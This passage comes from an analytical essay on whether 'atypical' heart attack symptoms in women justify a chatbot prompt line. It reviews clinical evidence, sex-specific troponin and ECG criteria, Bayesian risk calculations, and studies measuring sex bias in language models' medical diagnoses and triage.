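The evidence for the first two steps is good, though the gap between women and men is probably around five percentage points and age matters more than sex. The third step also has decent support beyond the late diagnoses that Mills and colleagues report. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* includes a 1983 study of 100 heart attack patients, in which those without the classic pain behind the breastbone were significantly less likely to be diagnosed before they died.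 Schulte and Mayrovitz cite research in which about 30% of women's heart attacks went unrecognised, compared with 16% of men's. Men still had a higher rate of unrecognised heart attacks, 2.67 per 1,000 people per year against 1.69 in women, because they have more heart attacks overall.

Estimates of how long women and men take to reach care vary. Mehta, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gender-Related Differences in Chest Pain Syndromes*, write that women take about 30 to 45 minutes longer than men. Schulte and Mayrovitz review other work in which women called an ambulance three minutes later than men and arrived ten minutes later. In a Swedish cohort, men and women took equally long overall, but among patients over 65, 30.5% of women and 25% of men took more than four hours.

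In a Chinese cohort in the same review, women arrived later than men at every age, but the gap vanished once the researchers controlled for the type of symptom. This is the most useful result for the developer because, if it holds elsewhere, women come late because of the symptoms they have, and a warning about those symptoms addresses the cause of the delay. Symptoms can also slow the ambulance. Women more often report vomiting as their main complaint, and such calls are less likely to get a high-priority response.

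Symptoms can't fully explain women's delays in care, though. *Chest Pain in Women*, a review, describes a Swedish study of 2,393 patients' charts in which women who came in with chest pain waited on average 36 minutes longer than men for admission. A prompt sentence about nausea and back pain would not have helped these women, because they came in with chest pain.

Kwok and colleagues found that patients with atypical symptoms or no chest pain had about twice the odds of dying as patients with typical symptoms (odds ratio 2.07, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.50). If 5% of patients with typical symptoms died, about 10% of the others would. The size of the effect varied widely between studies (I² = 99%).

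Patients with atypical presentations had double the odds of death, but they were also sicker. Two of the three strongest predictors of an atypical presentation were a history of heart failure and a worse Killip class, which grades how badly the heart is failing. People with failing hearts are more likely to die of a heart attack whether or not their chest hurts. Late treatment probably accounts for some of the extra deaths, since treatment works best early, but the pooled odds ratio can't show how many. *Chest Pain in Women* adds that having no chest pain predicts death more strongly in women than in men.

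Whether a warning would change any of this is mostly guesswork. *Cardiac symptom attribution and knowledge of the symptoms of acute myocardial infarction*, a worldwide review, found that people recognize chest pain as a heart attack symptom but know too little about back pain, jaw pain or nausea, and that fewer than half of patients had attributed their symptoms to the heart. The reviewers suggest that this lack of knowledge might be one reason women come for treatment later and die more often. Only a trial of a warning could show that it shortens the delay.

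### The case against the word

The simplest objection is that the label misdescribes women. Most women with heart attacks have chest pain. *Sex Differences in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reviews several studies in which around 90% did. Martha Gulati, who co-wrote the 2015 review above, has argued that "women are also having typical symptoms", according to MDedge's *Women and ACS*. A woman with crushing chest pain who has heard that women's heart attacks are different could conclude that her pain has another cause.

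Another objection is that "atypical" makes men the norm. The George Institute's *Time to re-define sex-specific symptoms of acute coronary syndrome, say researchers* explains that doctors call women's extra symptoms atypical because they differ from what men generally have. *Looking After HER HEART; Let's Talk About Women's Heart Health* (Norris and Mulvagh, 2024), an editorial in a Canadian cardiology journal, criticizes clinicians for labelling women "atypical" or "low-risk" using models developed and validated mainly in men.

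The history partly supports this, since most of the patients behind the classic description were men. But the two objections are in tension. If nearly all women with heart attacks have chest pain, it is not a male standard, and it fits women reasonably well. The second objection is really about the accompanying symptoms. Nausea, which 39% of women with ACS have in the largest meta-analysis, is too common to be called "atypical" in either sex.

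A separate standard for women hasn't helped much so far either. According to Mehta and colleagues, a questionnaire built specifically for women's angina did not substantially improve diagnosis.

### Guidelines that dropped it

A third objection is that "atypical" sounds like "probably not the heart". Gulati, Levy and colleagues (2021) acted on this objection in *2021 Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain*, written on behalf of the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and five other societies. Their recommendation begins "Chest pain should not be described as atypical", because the word doesn't help to find the cause and "can be misinterpreted as benign in nature". They recommend that doctors choose between "cardiac", "possibly cardiac" and "noncardiac". According to the supporting text, partly reproduced in The Skeptical Cardiologist's blog post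 *Cardiac Chest Pain* (2021), doctors coined the term for angina without typical chest symptoms but more often use it to mean that the symptom has nothing to do with the heart.

The terms replacing "atypical," such as "possibly cardiac" and "noncardiac," describe what the doctor suspects is causing the pain rather than the pain itself. A doctor can write "atypical" without deciding whether the heart is the cause, but it is hard to write "possibly cardiac" without ordering an ECG. The new terms don't protect a patient whose doctor wrongly chooses "noncardiac."

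Gulati and colleagues also widened the meaning of chest pain. They count discomfort in the shoulders, arms, neck, back, upper abdomen or jaw as equivalent to pain in the chest, along with breathlessness and fatigue, and they want anyone who suddenly develops these symptoms to call an ambulance. Under this rule, the woman using the chatbot should call because she has upper back pain and breathlessness, and so should a man with the same symptoms. Applying the rule doesn't require a theory of how women's heart attacks differ from men's.

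The 2021 recommendation had covered one word and one symptom. Five years later, in the new universal definition of MI, Mills and colleagues discourage both "typical" and "atypical" for heart attack symptoms generally, because symptoms labelled "atypical" are more common in women and "may contribute to delayed diagnoses". They suggest "chest discomfort" as a better name for the main symptom. They advise doctors to ask systematically about additional symptoms, particularly in women, older people and people with diabetes, while remembering that most of these patients do have chest pain. However, they keep the old idea elsewhere in the document, where they write that many people "do not have classical symptoms".

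### Whether the word itself does harm

No one seems to have measured whether calling symptoms "atypical" itself delays care. Gulati and colleagues gave their recommendation the highest strength but graded the evidence as limited data, one step above expert opinion. Mills and colleagues write that the symptoms "may" contribute to delay, and the George Institute writes that the labels "could" do so. *Sex Differences in Acute Coronary Syndromes* is more definite, attributing part of the delay to the repeated message that women's symptoms are atypical. But the studies of delay compared patients with different symptoms, and none of the results above separates the effect of a symptom from the effect of its name. A simple test would give doctors case notes that differ only in whether they say "atypical chest pain" or plainly describe the pain, then compare how many doctors in each group order an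 ECG.

It isn't clear who is supposed to misunderstand the word "atypical." The guideline's concern was how people use the word in general, whereas AAFP's *Chest Pain Evaluation*, a summary for family doctors, says the reason for dropping it is that patients may take it to mean benign.

There is indirect evidence that dismissing chest pain can harm patients. *How should CT coronary angiography be integrated into the management of patients* reports that a third of coronary events happen to people whose first diagnosis was "non-cardiac" chest pain. This could be true even if doctors were right about nearly all of those people. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients and sends 800 home as non-cardiac. If 20 of them and 40 of the other 200 later have a coronary event, the 800 account for a third of all events, although the clinic was right about 97.5% of them. More worryingly, the same article reports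 that 10% of patients whom a national guideline would have excluded from further tests turned out to have significant coronary disease.

A doctor who hears "atypical" as "less likely" may also be correct, depending on where the doctor works. In *Validation of European Society of Cardiology pre-test probabilities*, 1,613 people with suspected stable angina had coronary artery scans. Among men over 70 with typical angina, 61% had an obstructed artery, but the figure was below 15% in every group of women under 70 with atypical or nonanginal pain.

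Mehta and colleagues conclude the opposite, that typicality no longer identifies patients with obstructed arteries and should not guide decisions. They base this on recent cohorts in which the standard methods greatly overestimated disease, most of all in women. The old probabilities are certainly out of date. Diamond and Forrester's estimate for men in their sixties with typical angina was 94%, while the European estimate for men over 70 is 52%. But the scans suggest that the old probabilities, though inaccurate, still rank patients in roughly the right order.

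All of this concerns stable pain. The Edinburgh interviews showed that the textbook descriptions help much less in an emergency department. According to Gulati and colleagues, only about 5.1% of emergency patients with chest pain have ACS, so a doctor who assumes that a patient's chest pain does not come from the heart will usually be right, whether or not the pain is called atypical.

### Positions in between

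Few cardiologists hold either extreme. In *Sex Differences in Symptom Presentation in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, Van Oosterhout, de Boer and colleagues (2020) accept that women with ACS have different symptoms from men, but stress that the overlap is considerable. They reject both "typical" and "atypical", arguing that the differences are no longer atypical because researchers have documented them for years. Gulati instead keeps the category of typical symptoms and says that women have them too. Press officers interpreted the meta-analysis in opposite ways. The George Institute called for new sex-specific symptoms, while the European Society of Cardiology's headline was that women's symptoms are not all that different.

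Cardeillac and colleagues stand closer to the developer. They conclude that ACS has a "female presentation", and they still want both labels gone.

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, takes nearly the opposite position. It keeps the terms typical and atypical angina for stable chest pain and defines them by three features much like Diamond and Forrester's, but with a wider area for the pain. It forbids separate definitions for men and women, and for emergencies it instructs, "Do not assess symptoms of an ACS differently in men and women". NICE does count being male as something that makes angina more likely, so sex affects the estimate of risk but not how symptoms are defined. NICE's approach conflicts with that of Gulati and colleagues, who recommend that doctors taking a history from a woman with chest pain emphasise the accompanying symptoms that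 are more common in women with ACS.

Sagristà-Sauleda and Barrabés would replace the categories with a scale. Chest pain could be "highly suggestive", "suggestive", "compatible" or "not very suggestive" of angina, and doctors could use the same wording for other diseases. They note that pain when breathing in is atypical of angina but typical of an inflamed heart lining, so the meaning of "atypical" depends on which disease the doctor has in mind.

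### Both usages in the medical literature

Medical writing still uses "atypical" despite the recommendations against it. The UCSF handbook says that patients with ACS often have atypical symptoms. *Atypical Presentations of Myocardial Infarction*, a review of case reports, says that women "often present with atypical symptoms", which is almost exactly the developer's sentence. Mehta and colleagues reject the distinction between typical and atypical symptoms, but write in the same article that women are more likely to have atypical angina. Gopal and colleagues, in their 2026 review, list women's "atypical" symptoms in one paragraph and mention in the next that the American guideline removed the term.

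Some use of the word "atypical" is unavoidable. Kwok and colleagues pooled studies of atypical presentations, so they had to use the word those studies used, and any review of older research has the same problem.

A language model trained on medical text learns both usages of "atypical". The older one probably dominates because it had four decades to accumulate before the 2021 guideline, and a model whose training data ended before August 2026 was not trained on the new universal definition. When a developer writes "atypical" in a system prompt, the word doesn't indicate which meaning applies. It could mean pain with two features out of three, pain that burns, no pain in the chest, a symptom men seldom mention, or a complaint that probably isn't caused by the heart.

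## When a patient's sex should change the medical answer

Women and men should often get the same medical answer, but sometimes a patient's sex changes what the best answer is, and a model that treats both alike is then wrong about one of them. Different answers for a woman and a man are therefore not enough to show that a chatbot is biased. The symptom checker Docus AI, for example, rated a man's probability of ACS as high and a woman's as moderate on identical symptoms. Some gap might have been correct, because women in their forties have fewer heart attacks than men of that age.

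### From the frequency of a symptom to one patient's risk

Khan and Paasche-Orlow pointed out that the frequency of a symptom among women with heart attacks is different from the risk of a heart attack in a woman with that symptom. Calculating the second from the first with Bayes' theorem also requires the prior risk, meaning how likely a heart attack was before anyone asked about the symptom, and how often people who are not having a heart attack have the same symptom.

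In the largest meta-analysis, 26% of women and 21% of men with ACS had no chest pain, and those figures can serve as estimates for MI here. Suppose for now that the prior risk is 10% for both sexes and that half of patients without an MI also have no chest pain. Out of 1,000 women, 100 are having an MI, and 26 of them have no chest pain. Of the other 900, 450 have no chest pain. So 26 of the 476 women without chest pain, or 5.5%, are having an MI. For men, the figure is 21 of 471, or 4.5%.

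The absence of chest pain roughly halves the risk in both sexes, and the difference in symptoms puts the woman's risk only one percentage point above the man's.

If the woman's prior risk is 8% instead of 10%, 80 out of 1,000 such women are having an MI. About 21 of them have no chest pain, as do 460 of the other 920. A woman without chest pain therefore has a 4.3% risk of MI, slightly below the man's 4.5%. The two-point difference in prior risk more than cancels the effect of the difference in symptoms.

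The two effects balance when the woman's prior risk is about 8.2%. More generally, they balance when women's odds of an MI are 21/26, or 81%, of men's. If women's odds are lower than that, a man without chest pain is at greater risk than a woman without it, even though women's heart attacks are more often painless.

### Measured figures in place of the assumed ones

Four studies give the share of women and men who turned out to have the disease. *Predicting acute coronary syndrome in males and females with chest pain* covers 3,727 people in France who called an emergency line about chest pain. *Diagnostic Performance of a Mnemonic for Warning Symptoms* covers 3,400 emergency patients in Thailand. *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* (Bima, 2025) reports on 7,137 patients with suspected MI in several countries. The fourth is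 the Edinburgh study by Ferry and colleagues.

| Study | Diagnosis | Women | Men | Women's odds as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French emergency calls | ACS | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| Thai emergency patients | ACS | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| Bima | MI | 14% | 19% | 72% |
| Ferry and colleagues | Type 1 MI | 12% | 16% | 74% |

In every row, women's odds are below 81% of men's, so the lower base rate outweighs the difference in chest pain. The French callers all had chest pain, so their figures are only a rough guide to patients without it. The women in Bima's study were also older than the men (a median of 65 against 59), so the gap between a woman and a man of the same age would probably be wider. But if doctors miss heart attacks more often in women, women's true base rate is higher than the table shows, which would narrow the gap.

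In the Thai study, 41% of patients without ACS had no chest pain, rather than the assumed half. Combining that figure with the Thai base rates and the meta-analysis's 26% and 21% gives an ACS risk of about 4% for a woman without chest pain and 10% for a man without it. This calculation mixes data from different hospitals, and it probably overstates both risks, because only 8% of the Thai patients with ACS lacked chest pain. About 3% of all the Thai patients without chest pain had ACS.

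The Edinburgh patients can be counted directly, so no formula is needed. Among those without chest pain, 6 of 58 women (10.3%) and 13 of 104 men (12.5%) had a type 1 MI. With so few patients, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 21% for women and from 7% to 20% for men. Including type 2 MIs reverses the order, with 13 of the 58 women (22%) and 18 of the 104 men (17%) having had an MI.

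The Edinburgh risks are much higher than the Thai ones because doctors had already selected the Edinburgh patients for a troponin test, and doctors seldom order one for a patient without chest pain unless something else worries them. Only 8% of the Edinburgh women without a type 1 MI lacked chest pain, far below the assumed half. People who type their symptoms into a chatbot haven't been selected this way, and their prior risk is probably lower than in any of these groups.

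The calculation suggests that the developer's line is incomplete. It supplies only one of the three inputs, and the missing base rate tends to point in the opposite direction. A model that relied on the line and ignored the base rate would rank the woman's risk above the man's, when the reverse is more likely. The ranking hardly matters for the advice, though. If a risk of one in 25 is enough to send someone for an ECG and a troponin test, it is enough for both patients.

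### Test results that mean different things in women and men

Once a patient has had the tests, sex can matter more concretely, because the troponin limit is lower for women than for men. Mills and colleagues explain that laboratories base the limit on healthy people because heart attacks can't be diagnosed independently of troponin, so nobody can check which value best identifies them. With the newest troponin T tests, the limit for women is half the limit for men. A single limit falls in between, and Mills and colleagues call separate limits "necessary" because a shared one could leave women's heart attacks unrecognised.

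The test that the Edinburgh hospital used has limits of 16 nanograms per litre (ng/L) for women and 34 ng/L for men. A level of 20 ng/L is therefore raised in a woman but normal in a man, so a model can't classify it without the patient's sex.

In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome. Using a lower troponin limit for women raised the share of women diagnosed with a type 1 MI from 16% to 22%, while using a higher limit for men lowered the share of men diagnosed from 23% to 21%. These changes in diagnosis do not by themselves show whether separate limits help patients.

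The High-STEACS trial, of which the Edinburgh interviews were a part, then tried separate limits for women and men on 48,282 patients. Hospitals replaced an older test that had one limit with a more sensitive test that had two. According to *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, the number of women with recognised heart muscle damage rose by 42%, and the number of men by 6%. But women with damage received about half as many treatments for coronary disease as men. The bad outcome the trial tracked occurred in 18% of these women before the change and 17% after it, and in men it fell from 18% to 15%. Chance could explain both differences.

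The new limits may have worked, with doctors then failing to act on them. Or many of the extra women may have had damage that no coronary treatment would have helped. The trial can't easily separate these explanations, partly because women had coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, half as often as men. As a result, the doctors who settled the diagnoses may have missed some type 1 MIs.

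Bima goes further and argues for a single limit. The first blood test caught 77% of MIs in women and 79% in men with one limit of 26.2 ng/L, compared with 85% in women and 74% in men with separate limits. After repeat tests and other evidence, the choice of limit changed the final diagnosis in only 27 of the 7,137 patients. Bima concludes that separate limits created a disparity between the sexes where there had been almost none. One co-author, María Rubini Giménez, later helped write the 2026 definition that calls separate limits necessary. Montgomery, Ashburn and Snavely (2025), in *Sex-specific high-sensitivity troponin T cut-points have similar safety but lower efficacy*, likewise found no safety advantage from separate limits in a US cohort.

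A developer does not have to settle this dispute, because each troponin test has its own limit and a hospital can tell the model which limit its laboratory applies. Age complicates the reading about as much as sex does. Mills and colleagues report that one in three patients over 75 with a possible MI has a raised troponin level, compared with one in 20 under 50, yet no test has an approved limit adjusted for age.

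ECG criteria also differ by sex in two of the chest leads, V2 and V3. Doctors diagnose ST-segment elevation in these leads at 1.5 millimetres in women, 2 in men aged 40 or over and 2.5 in younger men. In all other leads the criterion is 1 millimetre for everyone. *Sex differences in electrocardiographic patterns among patients with acute coronary syndromes*, a recent clinical study, gives the women's figure for V2 and V3 as 1 millimetre, so a model could pick up the wrong number from the literature.

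The criteria may not go far enough. Smith, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Female anatomies disguise ECG abnormalities following myocardial infarction*, built computer models of the hearts and torsos of 20 women and 20 men from MRI scans. They shifted and rotated each heart in 42 ways, within the range found in real people, which made 1,720 anatomies. They simulated five ECGs for each anatomy, one with a healthy heart and the others in the first hours and weeks after an artery was blocked in each of two places.

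The ST segment rose less in the female anatomies, although the blockage cut off blood to the same share of the heart muscle in every anatomy. When the blockage affected the front of the heart, the average rise in lead V4 was 1.85 millimetres in female anatomies and 3.32 in male ones. The main reason was that women's hearts sit higher in the chest, further from the electrodes relative to the heart's size. A change in the heart's position alone altered whether the ECG met the criteria in 75% of female anatomies and 65% of male ones.

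That last gap is weaker evidence than the 8,600 simulated ECGs suggest. If the percentages refer to the 20 original bodies of each sex, it amounts to two bodies. The simulations also left out electrical noise and the effect of breast tissue on where nurses place the electrodes. Smith and colleagues think the breast tissue would widen the difference. Any new criteria would need to be confirmed in real patients, but the physical explanation is sound and gives a reason to treat a normal ECG in a woman with some caution.

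Generalisations about how women describe pain are a much weaker reason to change the answer. Rubini Gimenez and colleagues found no useful difference between the sexes even when they combined several features of chest pain. The claim that women describe their pain differently also includes no number to compare a patient against, so two clinicians, or two runs of a model, can both accept it and draw opposite conclusions about the same woman.

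### How a true fact about women can lower urgency

Wong's headache experiment is the clearest case of a language model using a real difference between the sexes badly. The patient's headache, blurred vision and morning nausea suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong gave three models the same text from women and men aged 25, 38 and 65, and from a 38-year-old of unstated sex. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 trials. The models had to reply in a fixed format with a diagnosis, a severity score, an urgency level and one of three actions: emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care.

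The table gives the share of runs in which the model chose the emergency room.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sex not given, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

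The models rated the young women's symptoms about as severe as the men's, between 7 and 9 out of 10, but their diagnoses differed. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a build-up of pressure in the skull that doctors often manage outside hospital, is five to nine times as common in women as in men. Claude gave this diagnosis to the 25-year-old woman in all 30 runs. It also mentioned IIH for the 25-year-old man every time, but in 96.7% of runs it added a possible mass in the skull, and it sent him to the emergency room equally often. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass or tumour in a third of its runs for the man and in none for the woman. At 65, when IIH is rare, the gap between the sexes disappeared in all three models.

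Wong proposes that the model chooses a diagnosis linked to the patient's sex and then picks the urgency that usually goes with it. The Claude and GPT results fit this explanation well. Gemini's fit less well, since it mentioned a mass in 87% of its runs for the 25-year-old woman but never sent her to the emergency room. Claude diagnosed IIH in most 38-year-old women and sent every one of them to the emergency room. The diagnosis evidently isn't the only thing that affects the urgency. Wong did not test the explanation directly, for instance by having the models choose the urgency before naming a diagnosis.

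A true base rate can mislead here, as invented numbers show. Suppose that, in a large group of young men, ten have these symptoms: one has a tumour, one has IIH and eight have something harmless. In an equally large group of young women, fifteen have the symptoms: one has a tumour, six have IIH and eight have something harmless. A woman with the symptoms is less likely than a man to have a tumour (one in 15 against one in 10), so a model that bases urgency on the chance of a tumour will treat her as less urgent. But IIH also needs urgent investigation, because it can permanently destroy a patient's sight. The chance of having either condition is seven in 15 for her and two in 10 for him, so her case should be treated as at least as urgent as his.

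The correct fact about women shows which diagnosis is most likely, but triage depends on how bad the consequences of waiting could be. Wong therefore recommends that a triage system judge urgency from the symptoms, separately from the diagnosis, and that testers compare the system's diagnoses for women and men as well as its actions.

Wong's discussion treats the lower urgency the models assigned to women as a mistake, but no clinicians judged the cases, so it is hard to say how wrong the models were. If every such patient belongs in an emergency room, Claude was right about the 25-year-old man and badly wrong about the woman. If an eye examination within a day or two is safe, Claude may have sent the man to the emergency room unnecessarily. Many of the replies that chose a doctor's appointment for the woman also urged a prompt or urgent assessment, which the three action categories did not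 capture. Because the 30 runs repeat one case, the 6.7% figure measures how consistently a model answered that prompt, not how often it undertriages women.

### Two standards of fair treatment

Wong starts from the principle that identical symptoms should get the same urgency unless sex is relevant to the urgency itself. This combines two standards that testers often use separately.

Under the equal-treatment standard, a model should give identical cases the same answer. Testers like this standard because they can apply it with counterfactual pairs, without knowing the right answer. Under the other standard, the model should treat patients differently where a real difference between groups requires it. To apply that standard, testers need a reference answer for each patient.

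Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions that also test for the opposite error, treating groups alike when they should be distinguished. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question is about a shop that bans headwear. An employer in the United States may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

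They scored ten models on two measures. *Difference awareness* is the share of cases in the first half where the model picks the correct group. *Contextual awareness* measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. It is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of cases in the second half where the model wrongly distinguished between the groups.

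A medical version might have 100 questions in which sex matters, such as reading a troponin level, and 100 in which it doesn't, such as whether crushing chest pain calls for an ambulance. If a model gets 60 of the first kind right and wrongly treats women and men differently in 20 of the second, its difference awareness is 60/100, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75. With a new prompt to pay more attention to sex, it might get 80 of the first kind right but wrongly treat women and men differently in 60 of the second. Its difference awareness would rise to 0.80, but its contextual awareness would fall to 80/(80 + 60), or 0.57.

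Wang and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. Prompts that encouraged models to notice group differences improved the first measure and worsened the second. Prompts that told models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every test, sometimes by reversing a correct answer. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which had near-perfect scores on established fairness tests, seldom scored above 0.75 on either new measure.

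Those models date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues left out medical reasons for treating groups differently. The results are better read as a warning about such prompts than as an estimate of their effects in a hospital.

Their distinction between descriptive and normative questions carries over to medicine more directly. Descriptive questions ask about facts, such as whether healthy women have lower troponin levels. Normative questions depend on values, such as how many unnecessary ambulance trips are acceptable to catch one heart attack in time. The probability calculation above can inform the ambulance question, but even with a model that is more accurate about women and men, somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies sending an ambulance.

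Models may be poor judges of when sex matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) tested whether models considered a patient's gender relevant or necessary to a case, and also assigned the models themselves a gender. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, judged the patient's gender necessary in 15.4% of cardiology cases when it played a man and in none when it played a woman. GPT-4.1 was more consistent. The 15.4% figure matches two cases out of 13, so the cardiology result is weak evidence. In some specialties, models called gender necessary more often than they called it relevant, which is contradictory regardless of the number of cases.

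### Both standards on the running example

If a man of 52 has the same nausea, breathlessness and upper back pain as the woman, who is also 52, equal treatment requires the chatbot to give them the same advice. The other standard lets it consider that women's heart attacks are slightly more often painless and that women of 52 have fewer of them. The first fact is a reason for more concern about her and the second for less, but on the figures above, neither changes the risk enough to justify sending one patient for tests and leaving the other at home. Both standards therefore lead to the same advice, as does the American guideline's rule that anyone with sudden symptoms like these should call an ambulance.

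The standards can still conflict over what else the chatbot writes. If it gives each patient a probability, a somewhat lower figure for the woman may be accurate but fails a strict equal-treatment test. Docus's "moderate" for the woman and "high" for the man could be defended as accurate, provided the patient's next step didn't depend on the label. But a member of the public who reads "moderate" may well decide to wait, and then an accurate estimate has led to worse advice for her.

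At the hospital, the right answer can differ by sex. Suppose both patients have a troponin level of 20 ng/L on the Edinburgh test and an ST segment raised by 1.7 millimetres in leads V2 and V3. By the current criteria, her troponin is raised and her ECG counts as ST-segment elevation, but neither is true for him. A model that gave both patients the same reading would pass a counterfactual test but misread one patient's results. If the hospital uses Bima's single limit instead, neither patient's troponin is raised, but her ECG still meets the criteria and his doesn't. His results don't rule out a heart attack, so he needs a second blood test and another ECG.

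## What models do with a patient's sex when the prompt gives no guidance

The line about women in the developer's prompt can only correct an error the chatbot would otherwise make. To find out whether language models make such errors, some researchers ask a model to invent patients, then count the women. Others describe a patient to the model, change only the sex and compare the answers. A model can leave women out of the cases it writes and still judge a real woman's symptoms correctly, so neither test can replace the other.

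### Women missing from the cases that models write

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, tested for both problems. They first asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), to write short presentations of patients with 15 cardiovascular conditions. They used ten wordings of the request and repeated each 100 times, which gave 1,000 patients per condition and 15,000 per model. They then compared the share of men among these patients with US national data.

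GPT-4 overrepresented men among the patients it wrote for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients and 88% of its patients with high blood pressure, although about half of real patients with each condition are men. GPT-4o did somewhat better. It overrepresented men for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women for the other four, by an average of 17 points. But 92.7% of its 1,000 heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% in the US data.

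Medical teachers already use GPT-4 to write cases, and students who learned from these cases would meet few women with heart disease. That is a harm, but it doesn't show that the model would miss a heart attack in a woman.

An excess of men in the model's output doesn't show that the model has learned the wrong rate of heart attacks in women. If 61% of heart attack patients are men, the most typical patient is a man. A model that always wrote the most typical patient would produce 1,000 men out of 1,000, even if it had learned the true share. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* quotes researchers who raise this possibility for two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both January 2025). This explanation works less well for heart failure and high blood pressure, where neither sex is much more typical than the other. For those conditions, GPT-4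 probably picked up an association between heart disease and men from its training text.

The settings explain only a little of the skew. Krieger and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and any value below 1 exaggerates the model's existing leanings by raising each option's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. A model that gave "man" a 61% probability would write it about 65% of the time at 0.7, far below 93%.

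Newer models don't always do better. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, researchers had two models generate 250 patients each. Men made up 64.7% of the patients from GPT-3.5 and 92.8% of those from its successor, compared with 49% of the UK population. (The article calls the successor GPT-4.0 in one place and GPT-4mini in another, so the exact version is uncertain.)

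### The same hospital notes with the sex changed

For their other test, Krieger and colleagues took 50 consecutive notes on cardiovascular patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They made a male and a female version of each note and asked GPT-4o for the ten most likely diagnoses, 100 times per version. They scored each list by how high it ranked the patient's discharge diagnosis.

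The patient's sex made no significant difference for 39 of the 50 notes. GPT-4o did worse on the woman's version of eight notes and better on the woman's version of the other three. In the table, a lower rank is better.

| Actual diagnosis | Average rank, woman | Average rank, man |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 9.11 | 6.23 |
| Atrial flutter | 10.61 | 8.88 |
| Carotid artery disease | 5.66 | 4.14 |
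| MI with ST-segment elevation | 2.75 | 2.02 |
| Cardiomyopathy | 10.87 | 10.35 |
| MI without ST-segment elevation | 10.91 | 10.47 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Pulmonary embolism, first note | 1.42 | 1.98 |
| Pulmonary embolism, second note | 10.04 | 10.52 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 1.02 | 1.43 |

On the note about an MI without ST-segment elevation, the heart attack's average rank was above 10 on a list of ten. That is possible only if a missing diagnosis counts as about 11, so GPT-4o almost never listed the heart attack for either sex. That omission matters much more than the gap of 0.44 between the woman and the man. On the note about an MI with ST-segment elevation, the heart attack came second or third for both, where a doctor reading the list would see it.

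GPT-4o wrote 93% of its invented heart attack patients as men. When Krieger and colleagues gave it real heart attack notes, changing the patient to a woman moved the correct diagnosis down by less than one place in its ranking. The skew in the invented cases poorly predicted how the model diagnosed women when it had their symptoms.

The 100 runs per version are the best feature of this experiment because they separate the effect of sex from the model's ordinary variation. They also make tiny differences statistically significant, such as 3.06 against 3.03 for coronary artery disease. The evidence that GPT-4o leans against women overall is weaker. Eight of the 11 notes favoured men and three favoured women, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time if each note were equally likely to favour either sex. All three notes that favoured women concerned blood clots in the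 veins or lungs. Krieger and colleagues treat the results as a source of hypotheses because the notes came from one hospital and the study did not measure delays in care.

Doctors sometimes mistake women's heart symptoms for anxiety, so Krieger and colleagues also checked where anxiety and panic disorder appeared on the lists, but only for the 11 notes that already showed a difference. In four of them, including the one on MI without ST-segment elevation, GPT-4o ranked anxiety higher for the woman. On the atrial fibrillation note, for example, its average rank was 6.48 for her and 8.06 for him, although the right diagnosis was nearly always at the top for both. This finding is small, but it is consistent with the mistake doctors make.

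### Diagnosis lists and ordinary variation

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, reported much larger differences. They wrote 50 cases across 44 specialties, choosing problems for which the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnostic steps. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) and DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, a name the company reuses for successive models. Each model answered each prompt ten times at each of three temperatures.

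In one experiment, the case didn't mention the patient's sex and the model had to answer "male" or "female". At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o mini chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini about 36%. All four labelled the cardiology patients male every time, and the psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patients female every time. (The paper's discussion describes cardiology as often labelled female, which contradicts its own results.)

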